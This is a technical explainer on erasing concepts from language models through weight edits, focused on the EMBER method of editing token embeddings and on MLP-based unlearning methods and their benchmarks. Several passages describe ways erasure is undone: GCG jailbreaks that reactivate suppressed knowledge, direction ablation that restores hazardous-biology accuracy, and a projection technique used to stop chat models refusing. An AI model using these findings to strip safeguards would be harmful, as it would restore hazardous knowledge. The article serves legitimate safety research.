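# Erasing a Concept from a Language Model by Editing Its Token Embeddings

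## What a token embedding is and what it means to erase a concept

Concept erasure is a lasting change to a trained language model's weights, intended to remove its knowledge of one subject, such as Harry Potter or uranium, while leaving its other knowledge intact. It is a form of machine unlearning, which aims to undo the effect of chosen training data without retraining the model from scratch. Most erasure methods for language models change the MLP layers, which researchers usually treat as the network's store of facts. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) proposed EMBER, which instead edits the token embeddings, the vectors into which the model first converts text. EMBER works alone or on top of an MLP method. Their paper reports tests on two small open models from 2024, Google's Gemma-2-2B-it and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and provides almost all the direct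 evidence on erasing concepts from text-generating models by editing token embeddings.

Developers want erasure so they can remove unwanted information that a model learned in training. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, list sensitive, private and copyrighted information. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, add hazardous knowledge, such as routes for chemical synthesis, and note that retraining a model with billions of parameters on a cleaned corpus is computationally infeasible. But Suslik and colleagues acknowledge that a censor could use a hard-to-reverse erasure method to suppress legitimate information.

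### From text to prediction

A program called a tokenizer first splits a sentence such as "Harry went to Hogwarts" into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma's vocabulary has 256,128 entries, according to *Gemma 2* (2024). Llama's has about 128,000, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an average of 3.94 English characters per token. Common words usually have their own token, and the tokenizer splits rarer ones into pieces. The Harry Potter tokens in the EMBER experiments include whole names like Hogwarts and Hermione, as well as the fragment "demort". Suppose that "Harry went to Hogwarts" splits into four tokens, one per word.

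Each token has a number, and the number picks out one row of a large table, the input embedding matrix E. That row is the token's embedding: a vector of 2,304 numbers in the Gemma model and 4,096 in the Llama model. Gemma's table therefore holds 256,128 × 2,304, or about 590 million, numbers, some 23% of all the parameters in the model. The lookup takes no account of context. "Harry" starts out as the same vector in a sentence about the prince as in one about the wizard. (Some transformers add a position vector at this point. Gemma 2 and Llama 3 bring in word order later, inside the attention layers, so the starting vector depends on the token and nothing else.)

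From there the model keeps one running vector at each token position, the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it, so that, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed* (2026) sets out formally, the stream at any depth is the initial state plus all the updates so far. Leaving aside some normalization steps, the vector at position $i$ after $L$ layers is

$$h_i^{(L)} = e_{t_i} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}\right)$$

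where $e_{t_i}$ is the row of E for the token at that position, $a_i^{(\ell)}$ is what the attention part of layer $\ell$ adds, and $m_i^{(\ell)}$ is what its MLP part adds. Gemma-2-2B has 26 such layers and Llama-3.1-8B has 32. The embedding remains a term of this sum to the end, though later layers can add vectors that cancel it. It also affects every other term, since each layer computes its output from a stream that began with the embedding.

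Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP. Attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones, so it can bring information from "Harry" to a later "Hogwarts", but not the reverse. The MLP works on one position at a time, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) notes. It multiplies the vector at that position by an input matrix, W_in, which produces a longer vector (9,216 numbers in Gemma, 14,336 in Llama). It then applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by an output matrix, W_out, to return to the original length. If some step in the model gets from "Hogwarts" to "a school for wizards", the usual account is that it happens in the MLP layers.

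The output matrix U, also called the unembedding matrix, comes after the last layer. Multiplying the final vector by U gives one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. After "Harry went to Hogwarts", a full stop and "with" would both score well.

### One table or two

E and U both hold one vector per token, so a model can use a single table for both. Gemma 2 does this, so its embeddings are called tied, while Llama 3 has two separate tables. Designers tie embeddings mostly to make models smaller, and *Gemma* (2024), the report on the first generation of Gemma models, gives this reason. Whether a model ties its embeddings now depends roughly on its size. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) still describes tying as standard in many small and medium models, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, while DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B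 keep the tables separate.

A tied table serves as both the input and output matrix, but training seems to make it more like an output matrix. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared two training runs of OLMo-1B, one tied and one untied. They fitted a linear map from one table to another, then measured how closely the two vectors for each token aligned, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The tied table scored 0.719 against the untied model's output matrix and 0.525 against its input matrix. A second pair of models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B, gave the same order (0.637 against 0.507). The researchers attribute the bias to a much stronger training signal from the output side early in training. When they scaled up the signal from the input side, the bias shrank.

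They did not examine Gemma-2-2B. If the pattern holds there, a row of Gemma's table mainly reflects when the token is likely to come next and, to a lesser degree, the information later layers use when the token appears in a prompt. Llama's E reflects only the latter, so editing the embeddings may not mean quite the same thing in the two test models.

Tying also makes an edit harder to confine. Changing a row of a shared table affects both how the model processes the token as input and how likely it is to produce that token as output, unless an engineer first makes two copies of the table. Suslik and colleagues edit only E, because in early experiments even small changes to U badly damaged the generated text. On Gemma, this implies that they use two copies.

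### The erasure problem

The method takes a model, a target concept and two sets of sentences, and produces an erased model. The concept set contains information about the target, and the neutral set does not. Ideally, the erased model answers questions about the concept no better than chance and performs as before on everything else. For each concept, Suslik and colleagues drew 300 sentences from Wikipedia pages about it and another 300 from English Wikipedia at large. They worked with 18 concepts, including Golf, Halloween, Heroin, Nazism and Uranium. These are stand-ins for knowledge that people have more reason to erase, such as weapons chemistry, and how well the results carry over to it is an open question.

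The definition requires a change to the weights, which excludes many methods developers use. *K-Bench* (2026) separates weight-based unlearning from methods that act while the model runs, such as corrupting the input, filtering the model's reasoning or altering its internal activations (often called steering). Some systems use a separate detector. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes this approach as scoring each request and triggering special handling instead of an ordinary answer when the score exceeds a threshold. A detector may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own machines, but it offers little protection once the weights are public, as they are for Gemma and Llama, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the detector.

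A method that changes the weights can also stop a model from expressing knowledge that its internal vectors still carry. *Do LLMs Really Forget* (2026) describes this problem in information-theoretic terms. An unlearning method can make the sensitive answer almost invisible in the output by changing only the final, decoding part of the model, but the amount of information in the hidden representations depends on the earlier part and stays above zero. Shankar and colleagues report an example from work by Lucki and colleagues on a benchmark of hazardous biology questions. Removing certain directions from an "unlearned" model's residual stream, without changing its weights, brought its accuracy back to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% for the original model.

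Shankar and colleagues distinguish three levels: suppression of behaviour, weakening of the internal representation, and true forgetting, in which the model is equivalent to one that never saw the data. They find no gradient-based method that reaches true forgetting. The EMBER experiments could not establish true forgetting, because they include no comparison model trained without the concept. They can show how far the scores fall and how easily further training restores them, which is weaker but useful evidence about removal.

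### How to measure an erasure

The main measure is concept accuracy, the share of questions about the erased concept that the model answers correctly. Suslik and colleagues used 100 questions per concept, 50 for choosing settings and 50 for the final test. One question asks for Harry Potter's middle name and offers James, John, Sirius and Lily. Each question has four options, so the target is 25%, the score expected from guessing. A score far below that would be suspicious, because a model must recognise the right answers to avoid them consistently. On 50 questions, guessing would score between about 13% and 37% in 95 cases out of 100, so results for a single concept are rough and vary much more than averages over all 18 concepts.

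Each question also has an open-ended version, without the options, and a second language model judges the answer. The multiple-choice version tests whether the erased model can still recognise the answer, and the open-ended version tests whether it can still produce it. Suslik and colleagues found multiple choice the harder test for erasure methods, with much lower concept accuracy on open-ended questions. Part of that difference arises because guessing gives a score of 25% on multiple choice and close to zero on open-ended questions. Because of guessing, a fall from 73% to 49% on multiple choice removes half of the accuracy above chance, although the score itself drops by only a third.

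Three other measures look for damage elsewhere:

- Similar-domain accuracy is the share of correct answers on related subjects that the erasure was supposed to spare. For Harry Potter, one such question asks for the fireworks-loving wizard in Tolkien.
- MMLU is a standard multiple-choice examination across many academic subjects, from which the experiments use a sample of 1,000 questions.
- The fluency scores come from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. A language model rates the responses to 150 of them for fluency and for how well they follow the instruction, and the two ratings are averaged.

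The unedited models set the starting point for all of these, as Suslik and colleagues report.

| Measure | Goal after erasure | Gemma, unedited | Llama, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy, multiple-choice | 25% | 73.3% | 84.4% |
| Concept accuracy, open-ended | near 0% | 52.3% | 67.1% |
| Similar-domain accuracy, multiple-choice | unchanged | 89.2% | 92.4% |
| Similar-domain accuracy, open-ended | unchanged | 81.9% | 79.3% |
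| MMLU | unchanged | 54.2% | 65.0% |
| AlpacaEval average | unchanged | 1.95 | 1.96 |

The similar-domain questions are easier than the concept questions. For the Republic of Ireland, for example, one of them asks for the capital of France. An erasure could therefore remove the model's detailed knowledge of a related subject and still score well on this measure.

Suslik and colleagues choose each method's settings using the harmonic mean of its scores for erasure, retention of other knowledge and coherence. This average is low if any one of the scores is low. They measure robustness only afterwards, and only with the chosen settings.

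Relearning accuracy is the erased model's concept accuracy after further training on text that discusses the concept but doesn't directly answer the test questions. The relearning gap is relearning accuracy minus concept accuracy just after erasure. A large gap suggests that the erasure suppressed much of the knowledge without removing it.

An erasure confined to the MLP layers changes the terms $m_i^{(\ell)}$ in the sum above, and therefore what later layers compute. It leaves the embedding table E unchanged, so "Hogwarts" still enters the model as the same vector $e_{t_i}$. This raises the question of how much of the concept remains in E.

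## How existing methods erase a concept through the MLP layers

The focus on MLP layers goes back to a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues, who interpreted the two matrices of an MLP layer as a memory made of keys and values. Each row of W_in is a key, a pattern that an incoming vector may match to some degree. The row of W_out with the same number is its value, the content that the layer adds to the residual stream when the match is good. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, build on this reading, under which the layer's output is a weighted sum of the values:

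$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,v_j,\qquad a_j=\sigma(k_j\cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the vector arriving from the residual stream, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the $j$-th rows of W_in and W_out, $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, and $m$ is the number of rows in each matrix. Researchers call each pair of rows a neuron and $a_j$ its activation. (Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 also multiply each activation by a gating value, which the formula leaves out.)

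When a model processes the prompt "Harry Potter studies at", keys that match the vector at the last position get large activations, and their values then raise the scores of tokens such as "Hogwarts". Researchers can see what a single value contributes through vocabulary projection, which multiplies the value by the output matrix U, as if it were the model's final vector, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a value in Llama 2 whose list includes "Harry", "Hog", "Vol", "Ministry" and "wand".

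Two papers from 2022 used this picture to intervene in models. Dai and colleagues identified "knowledge neurons" and showed that manipulating them changes a model's answers. Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, which finds an MLP layer that matters for recalling a fact and slightly changes one of that layer's matrices so that the subject's key retrieves a different answer. A successor, MEMIT, edits many facts at once.

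Fact editors can also erase facts if the new answer is a refusal. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 40 facts that Llama-2-7B had learned in pretraining, measuring how much the model's answers overlapped in wording with the correct ones. The overlap was 0.82 before any edit. ROME reduced it to 0.01 on the targeted facts, but also to 0.04 on the facts that the model should have kept, so the model was effectively broken. AlphaEdit, a later method that restricts changes to directions the retained knowledge does not depend on, did much better, with an overlap of 0.08 on the targeted facts and 0.69 on the facts to be kept. ROME also did better when the researchers merged several questions into one query with a single refusal as its target.

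But a concept involves many more than 40 facts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that to erase uranium this way, an engineer would have to list and edit every relation involving uranium that the model encodes. Editing whole neurons doesn't require such a list, but it is imprecise because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and each concept is spread over many neurons.

Suslik and colleagues tested EMBER alongside four methods that work without a list of facts: RMU, CRISP, PISCES and SNMF. They say all four operate on the MLP layers. RMU and CRISP train the model further, while PISCES and SNMF calculate the new weights directly.

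### Erasing by further training

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) comes from a 2024 paper by Nathaniel Li and colleagues on hazardous knowledge. It has no step that locates the concept. A developer picks a few consecutive layers and trains them until text about the concept produces a meaningless internal vector. The loss has this form:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in S_C}\big\lVert h_\theta(x)-c\,u\big\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in S_N}\big\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\big\rVert^2$$

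$S_C$ is the concept set and $S_N$ the neutral set. For a token in text $x$, $h_\theta(x)$ is the vector at the chosen layer in the model under training, and $h_0(x)$ is the corresponding vector in the original model. $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ sets the target vector's length. The first term pulls every concept-related vector towards the same arbitrary point, and the second, weighted by $\alpha$, penalises drift on neutral text. Suslik and colleagues tried values of $c$ from 30 to 1,000 and of $\alpha$ from 10 to 100, with three choices of layers per model.

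If the training works, later layers receive much the same noise for "Hogwarts" as for "Quidditch" and have little information to produce an answer from. But the loss has no term for the values that store the concept, so any change that scrambles the vectors on concept text will satisfy it, even one that leaves most of those values intact.

CRISP, by Ashuach and colleagues (2026), has a more specific target, which it finds with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network, trained on a language model's internal vectors. Its encoder converts a vector of a few thousand numbers into a much longer list that is almost entirely zeros, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from the few entries that are not zero. Each entry corresponds to a fixed direction $w_f$, called a feature, so the autoencoder approximates a vector as

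$$x\approx\sum_f m_f\,w_f$$

where $m_f$ is the activation of feature $f$. Because the autoencoder can use only a few features at a time, many of them come to stand for something a person can name, such as legal language or baseball. Some remain obscure.

CRISP runs the concept and neutral sets through the model and selects features that activate strongly on the concept set and weakly on the neutral set. It then trains the model to suppress those features on concept text and preserve them on neutral text. Another loss term protects coherence using harmless sentences that mention the concept (Suslik and colleagues generated 20 per concept). Training adjusts a low-rank adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to the existing weights.

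CRISP uses the autoencoder during training to measure how active the concept features are, then leaves it out of the finished model. The optimiser can reduce this activity in whatever way is easiest. CRISP therefore suppresses more selectively than RMU, but has no more control over which stored content changes.

### Erasing by editing the matrices

PISCES, the method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, applies a sparse autoencoder to the model's weights. The autoencoder is trained on the outputs of MLP layers, but it can also decompose the values $v_j$ because those outputs are weighted sums of them. The method has three steps.

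1. **Find the concept's features.** Vocabulary projection gives a list of tokens for every feature in every layer. PISCES keeps the features whose highest- or lowest-scoring tokens are dense with words about the concept, and a person checks the result.
2. **Find the rows of W_out that contain them.** The encoder gives the activation $m_f^{\,j}$ of each selected feature in each value $v_j$. PISCES selects a row if this activation reaches a set fraction $\tau$ of $\hat m_f$, the feature's highest activation in any row.
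3. **Rewrite those rows.** PISCES replaces the activation with $-\mu\,\hat m_f$, where $\mu$ sets the strength of the edit, and the decoder converts the list back into an ordinary vector. That vector takes the place of $v_j$.

The threshold exists because the autoencoder never rebuilds a vector perfectly. If PISCES rewrote every row, the small errors would add up and damage the model's other abilities.

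PISCES sets the feature's activation to a negative value, so a neuron that used to raise the scores of Harry Potter tokens now lowers them. Setting the activation to zero would only remove the feature. PISCES changes only W_out, so the keys in W_in still match the same patterns but retrieve different content.

PISCES doesn't require training the language model, but it does require autoencoders already trained for that model. The edit is fairly selective. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that, on Gemma, PISCES preserved 84% of the original accuracy on similar domains, compared with 77% for RMU and 38% for MEMIT.

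SNMF does without an autoencoder and derives its features from the concept and neutral sets alone. Suslik and colleagues built it for the EMBER experiments, using a technique that Shafran, Geiger and Geva had developed for interpreting MLP layers. For each layer, they record the activation of every neuron on every token in the two sets and arrange the numbers in a matrix $A$, with one row per neuron and one column per token. They then approximate it as a product of two smaller matrices:

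$$A\approx ZY,\qquad Y\ge 0$$

Each column of $Z$ describes a group of neurons that tend to activate together, and $Y$ records how strongly each token involves each group. The entries of $Y$ cannot be negative, which gives semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation its name and means that groups can only add to one another. Suslik and colleagues keep only the largest 1% of entries in each column of $Z$, which limits a group to 93 neurons in Gemma and 144 in Llama. Gemma has 100 groups per layer, or 2,600 in all, and Llama has 200 per layer, or 6,400 in all.

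Most of these groups are unrelated to the target. One in Gemma's first layer activated on the word "that", but one in the next layer activated on "Ministry", "Defence", "Sorting", "Chamber" and "owls", a fairly clear Harry Potter pattern. SNMF keeps a group only if its average strength on tokens found only in the concept set is more than twice its average strength on tokens found only in the neutral set. A language model then judges the remaining groups using two lists, the tokens that activate each group and the tokens its output promotes. On average, about 28 groups per concept in Gemma and 90 in Llama passed based on the first list, and 7 and 11 passed based on the second.

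A group is a set of neurons, whereas the weights to be edited are directions in the residual stream, so SNMF has to translate. If $z_j$ is the weight of neuron $j$ in the group, then

$$f^{\text{in}}=\sum_j z_j\,k_j,\qquad f^{\text{out}}=\sum_j z_j\,v_j$$

The first vector is the direction that most activates the group, and the second is the direction that the group adds to the stream. After scaling both to length 1 (marked by a hat), SNMF removes them from the keys and values of the neurons in the group:

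$$k_j\leftarrow k_j-\delta_{\text{in}}\,(k_j\cdot\hat f^{\text{in}})\,\hat f^{\text{in}},\qquad v_j\leftarrow v_j-\delta_{\text{out}}\,(v_j\cdot\hat f^{\text{out}})\,\hat f^{\text{out}}$$

At a strength of 1, the edited key has no component left along $\hat f^{\text{in}}$, so the neuron no longer responds to that direction. Suslik and colleagues also tried strengths of 4, 7 and 10. At 4, the component is reversed and three times its original size, so an input that used to raise the neuron's activation now tends to lower it. PISCES overcorrects in the same way with its negative feature values.

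The technique of projecting a direction out of the weights comes from Arditi and colleagues (2024), who used it to stop chat models from refusing requests. SNMF applies it only to neurons that pass a further filter, which keeps those that matter most across the concept's groups. The final edit changes fewer than 3% of the neurons in a Gemma layer and fewer than 5% in a Llama layer. Suslik and colleagues found that editing W_in alone usually erased more than editing W_out alone. They edit both because changing only the keys in W_in would leave the concept's unused values in W_out.

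### What remains in the weights

Hong and colleagues tested whether unlearning methods alter such values. They searched Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B for "concept vectors", rows of W_out that clearly encode one concept. Each model has 352,256 candidate rows. After a rough first filter, GPT-4 rated how clearly each remaining row's top 200 tokens pointed to a single concept, and the researchers reviewed the highest-rated rows by hand. They then added random noise to each row that was left, and kept the row only if the model's answers changed substantially on that concept and little on others. The resulting benchmark, ConceptVectors, has 285 vectors, 105 from Llama and 180 from OLMo, each with ten questions about its concept.

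For every method, Hong and colleagues compared the top tokens of the concept vector before and after unlearning. An overlap of 1 means that the two lists are identical. They also compared the model's answers with its own earlier answers, using BLEU, a measure of shared wording in which 1 is again a perfect match. These are some of the results for Llama:

| Method | Overlap of the vector's top tokens | Match with earlier answers, target concept | Match with earlier answers, other concepts |
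|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| RMU, enhanced | 0.722 | 0.129 | 0.253 |
| MEMIT, maximum entropy | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Needle | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

Gradient difference trains the model to predict text about the concept badly while keeping its behaviour on other text, and DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains it to prefer a different response to its original one. Both changed the model's answers a great deal but barely changed the concept vector. For two lists of 200 tokens, an overlap of 0.988 means about 199 are the same. Limiting the training to MLP layers made little difference. When Hong and colleagues restricted one method in this way, the overlap was still 0.983. Standard RMU barely changed the vector, but an enhanced version changed it about as much as MEMIT did.

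Needle is a reference method that is given the concept vector's location and damages only that row. It changed far fewer answers on the target concept than the other methods did, so much of the knowledge must be stored outside that row. Its near-perfect score on other concepts partly reflects how the vectors were selected, since Hong and colleagues chose ones that affected one concept and spared the rest when damaged.

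An intact row in W_out doesn't prove that the model can still use it. If training had disabled the matching key, the model couldn't retrieve the value, but this benchmark would still count it as a trace. Hong and colleagues therefore measured how strongly the concept vectors for ten concepts activated under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. On ordinary questions, the average activation was 2.50 in the original Llama and 1.42 after unlearning with DPO. An automated attack called GCG raised the unlearned model's average to 2.92, higher than in the original model without an attack, so the right prompt could reverse the suppression.

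Damaging the vectors themselves gave better protection. After Needle, the model's answers about the target concept had a match score below 0.05 with its earlier answers, even under hand-written jailbreaks, at settings that kept the score for other concepts at 0.7 to 0.8. This supports the idea that erasure should reach stored content, at least for concepts with a clear vector of their own. The benchmark provides little evidence about concepts spread over many rows. It also covers only MLP layers, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that attention layers may hold facts as well. They did not track the input embeddings.

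Of the four methods in the EMBER experiments, only RMU appears in this benchmark. PISCES and SNMF are designed to edit the values, so they would presumably change the concept vectors more. Geva co-wrote the key-value paper, ConceptVectors, PISCES and the EMBER paper, so these works are not fully independent support for one another.

### When the question changes

A simpler test of erasure is to ask for the same fact in another way. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) runs this test for 200 well-known people, using a Llama 3 model and four common training methods. Two of the methods train on questions and answers and reward a refusal, while the other two train on ordinary prose and make the target text less probable. The paper then measures how much probability the model assigns to the correct answer in three formats.

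| Model | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.1% | 77.5% | 71.5% |
| Refusal training | 19.3% | 51.1% | 67.4% |
| DPO | 23.5% | 56.3% | 68.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.5% | 39.5% | 57.2% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 24.5% | 36.1% | 57.5% |

Refusal training cut the probability of a correct answer by 58% on direct questions, the format closest to its training data, but by only about 5% on multiple choice. The model had mostly learned when to say "I don't know". Gradient ascent, which trains on prose, also worked well on fill-in-the-blank questions, but less well on multiple choice, where the correct output is a letter. Training had lowered the probability of "1947" in sentences about Stephen King, but not the probability of "A" when that letter stands for 1947 in a list of options.

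Guessing explains part of the difference, because it keeps the multiple-choice figures from falling much below 25%. Counting only the probability above that level, gradient ascent removed about 31% on multiple-choice questions, still well below the 49% it removed on fill-in-the-blank questions.

Suslik and colleagues found a similar dependence in methods that work on MLP layers. They normally choose each method's settings by its results on multiple-choice questions. For eight of the concepts they repeated the process with open-ended questions, and then gave both versions the multiple-choice test. These are the concept accuracies:

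| Method | Gemma, set on multiple choice | Gemma, set on open-ended | Llama, set on multiple choice | Llama, set on open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 74.2% | 74.2% | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| RMU | 43.2% | 41.5% | 25.2% | 24.2% |
| CRISP | 28.7% | 58.5% | 38.3% | 61.0% |
| PISCES | 60.5% | 66.8% | 51.5% | 76.0% |
| SNMF | 45.2% | 57.2% | 38.2% | 65.3% |

Except with RMU, settings that worked well on open-ended questions left models able to recognise many of the right answers on multiple-choice questions. For example, the Llama model erased with CRISP answered 13.8% of the open-ended questions correctly, down from 74.5%, but still picked the right option on 61% of the multiple-choice questions. Settings chosen on multiple choice transferred much better, also giving low scores on open-ended questions.

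Suslik and colleagues read this as evidence that unlearning depends on the form of the question. Edit strength may explain part of the result. A mild edit is enough to lower open-ended scores, so choosing settings on open-ended questions can favor an edit that does less damage to other knowledge. With CRISP on Llama, the settings chosen on multiple choice gave a stronger edit, which erased more of the concept in both formats. They also reduced open-ended accuracy on similar domains to 34.2%, compared with 61.5% under the settings chosen on open-ended questions.

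How well PISCES appears to work depends heavily on the test format. Gur-Arieh and colleagues evaluated it on open-ended questions, where it reduced Gemma's accuracy to 14.3% of its original level. In the later experiments, Gemma's multiple-choice accuracy after PISCES was still 60.5%, even with settings chosen for that format. Changing the values in W_out seems to make the model much less likely to produce the concept, but to have less effect on its ability to recognise it.

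Ye and colleagues argue that an eraser should act on the concept that a question activates in the model, because that concept stays constant across formats. Their method, ROCR (rank-one concept redirection), changes how the model interprets the concept's name. For example, they redirect "Stephen King" to "Donald Trump", and the model then answers questions about King with facts about Trump. ROCR makes a rank-one change to the weights, the same type of update that ROME applies to an MLP matrix. Such an update changes a matrix's output for one input direction and leaves its output for perpendicular directions unchanged. ROCR needs no training and takes seconds.

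Ye and colleagues report that ROCR makes a model forget more than the usual training methods do across question formats, preserves unrelated knowledge better and produces natural-sounding answers. But those answers are false, and redirecting a concept is not the same as removing it. If the facts about King are still in the later layers, a question that describes him without naming him might retrieve them.

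Of these methods, ROCR comes closest to changing what a name means to the model, which is also the goal of an embedding edit. RMU, CRISP, PISCES and SNMF change how the MLP layers process a token's vector but leave the vector that E supplies unchanged. After an SNMF edit at strength 1, for example, the selected neurons stop responding to the concept direction $\hat f^{\text{in}}$. But if the embedding of "Hogwarts" has a component in that direction, the component still enters the residual stream, where the attention layers and the unedited neurons can use it. The edit leaves more than 97% of the neurons in each Gemma layer unchanged.

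## What token embeddings hold about a concept

Suslik and colleagues edited E because they believe language models store a nontrivial part of their knowledge there. Earlier studies support some version of this belief. But "knowledge" can mean several things, and what an embedding edit removes depends on which kind of knowledge E holds.

The embedding row for "Hogwarts" might store facts, such as who founded the school and which houses it has, in which case erasing the row would delete them. It might hold only general meaning, which places Hogwarts among wizards, schools and magic, and erasing it would then remove information about what kind of thing Hogwarts is. Or it might work as an address, a pattern that later layers respond to by supplying facts from their own weights. Those facts would remain in the later layers after the row was erased.

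These readings are compatible, because a component that "Hogwarts" shares with "Quidditch" and "wand" could count as meaning and also match MLP keys that retrieve facts about Harry Potter.

### Facts in the rows

A single row of E has room for facts. *Concept Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2026) describes experiments, some of them by Sastre and Rosá, in which researchers froze a language model and adjusted one input vector until the model reproduced a whole text from it. Kuratov and colleagues did this with a text of 1,568 tokens. But these experiments optimised one vector for one text. Ordinary training adjusts every row and every layer together, so facts need not end up in E if other layers can hold them more easily.

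Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the inner layers of small transformers at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings, meaning E, U and a table of position vectors. In one task, the model received two integers between 1 and 512 and had to output a third, which the researchers had assigned to each pair at random. The model therefore had to memorize 262,144 separate associations of 9 bits each.

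| | All layers trained | Only embeddings trained |
|---|---|---|
| Associations recalled | 80.5% | 4.5% |
| Trainable parameters | 659,584 | 262,784 |
| Bits memorised per trainable parameter | 2.88 | 0.41 |

Guessing would get about 0.2% right, so a score of 4.5% means the embeddings stored something, at about a seventh of the usual efficiency. Zhong and Andreas conclude that in memorisation tasks, much of a model's "knowledge" can be stored in its input embeddings. That seems too strong for such a low score, and because they trained E and U together, the score doesn't show what E can store alone.

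Another of their results is better evidence. They trained only the input embeddings of a wider model on addition modulo 199, in which sums wrap round to zero at 199. The model got 68.3% of the sums in its training data right, but only 1.2% of new ones. It had evidently memorised answers instead of learning to add, and it could only have stored them in the input embeddings. So a model can store arbitrary associations in E when it can't store them elsewhere, but a normal model can also use its other weights.

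Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied two normally trained models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. For each subject $s$, they collected Wikipedia paragraphs and removed common words and word fragments, which left a set $A_s$ of likely attributes. They then applied vocabulary projection to a vector $x$ and took the 50 tokens with the highest scores, $T_{50}(x)$. The attributes rate is the percentage of those tokens that appear in the set:

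$$\text{attributes rate}(x)=100\times\frac{|T_{50}(x)\cap A_s|}{50}$$

| Vector | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the embeddings of the subject's tokens | 4.1% | 11.5% |
| Embedding of the subject's best token | 19.3% | 28.6% |
| Residual stream at the subject's last token, later layers | close to 50% | close to 50% |

In GPT-2, the best embedding row has about 10 attributes among its top 50 tokens, compared with about 25 for the vector in later layers. Geva and colleagues conclude that static embeddings encode some factual associations, but a model needs other components to extract a subject's attributes.

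Even this may overstate how many facts the rows store, because the measure counts any uncommon word from the paragraphs. "Rome" would count as an attribute of the Roman Republic whether the row stores a fact or is merely close to a related word. Picking the best token in hindsight also raises the average. But vocabulary projection reads early vectors less accurately than late ones, so it could miss facts that E holds in some other form. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole increase, because the rate keeps rising in the last few layers, where the method is more reliable.

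To find where the missing attributes come from, they set the MLP outputs at the subject's last token to zero across ten early layers of GPT-2. This lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while doing the same to the attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. Most of what the model adds to a subject's embedding therefore seems to come from the early MLP layers.

An older result seems to give more support to the idea that the embedding rows hold facts. *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?* (Dufter, Kassner and Schütze, 2021) compared BERT, an early transformer, with fastText, a much simpler method that learns one fixed vector per token. BERT had to fill the gap in sentences such as "Paris is the capital of ...". The fastText answer was the candidate whose vector was closest to the vector for "Paris". Both methods chose from a list of answers of the right type,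 in this case countries. The harder set of questions leaves out those whose answer can be guessed from a name, such as the nationality of someone with an Italian-sounding name.

| Method | Vocabulary | All questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | | 22.0% | 23.7% |
| fastText | 30,000 (BERT's own) | 26.9% | 16.8% |
| fastText | 120,000 | 34.3% | 25.0% |
| fastText | 250,000 | 37.7% | 29.0% |
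| fastText | 1,000,000 | 41.2% | 33.4% |
| BERT | 30,000 | 39.6% | 30.7% |

With a million entries, fastText beat BERT, but the method never used the relation in the question. It would give the same answer to any two questions about Paris that had the same list of candidates. To pick France from a list of countries, it only needs "Paris" to lie closer to "France" than to the other countries, which is an association. The vocabularies of Llama and Gemma are about as large as the 120,000-entry and 250,000-entry vocabularies in the table, but their embeddings are trained alongside dozens of other layers, so fastText's scores are weak evidence of how many facts those embeddings hold.

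Multiple-choice tests also supply a list of candidates. The result therefore suggests that a model that has lost the detailed facts about a concept could still get some questions right if the embeddings of the subject and the right answer are close. This could be one reason erasure methods that leave E unchanged do worse on multiple choice, though Dufter and colleagues did not test erasure.

### General meaning

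The evidence that rows hold general meaning is more direct. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether static embeddings carry meaning or are placeholders, with all the meaning added by later layers. They used a standard algorithm to sort all 50,265 embeddings from RoBERTa-base, a transformer similar to BERT, into 200 clusters of nearby vectors.

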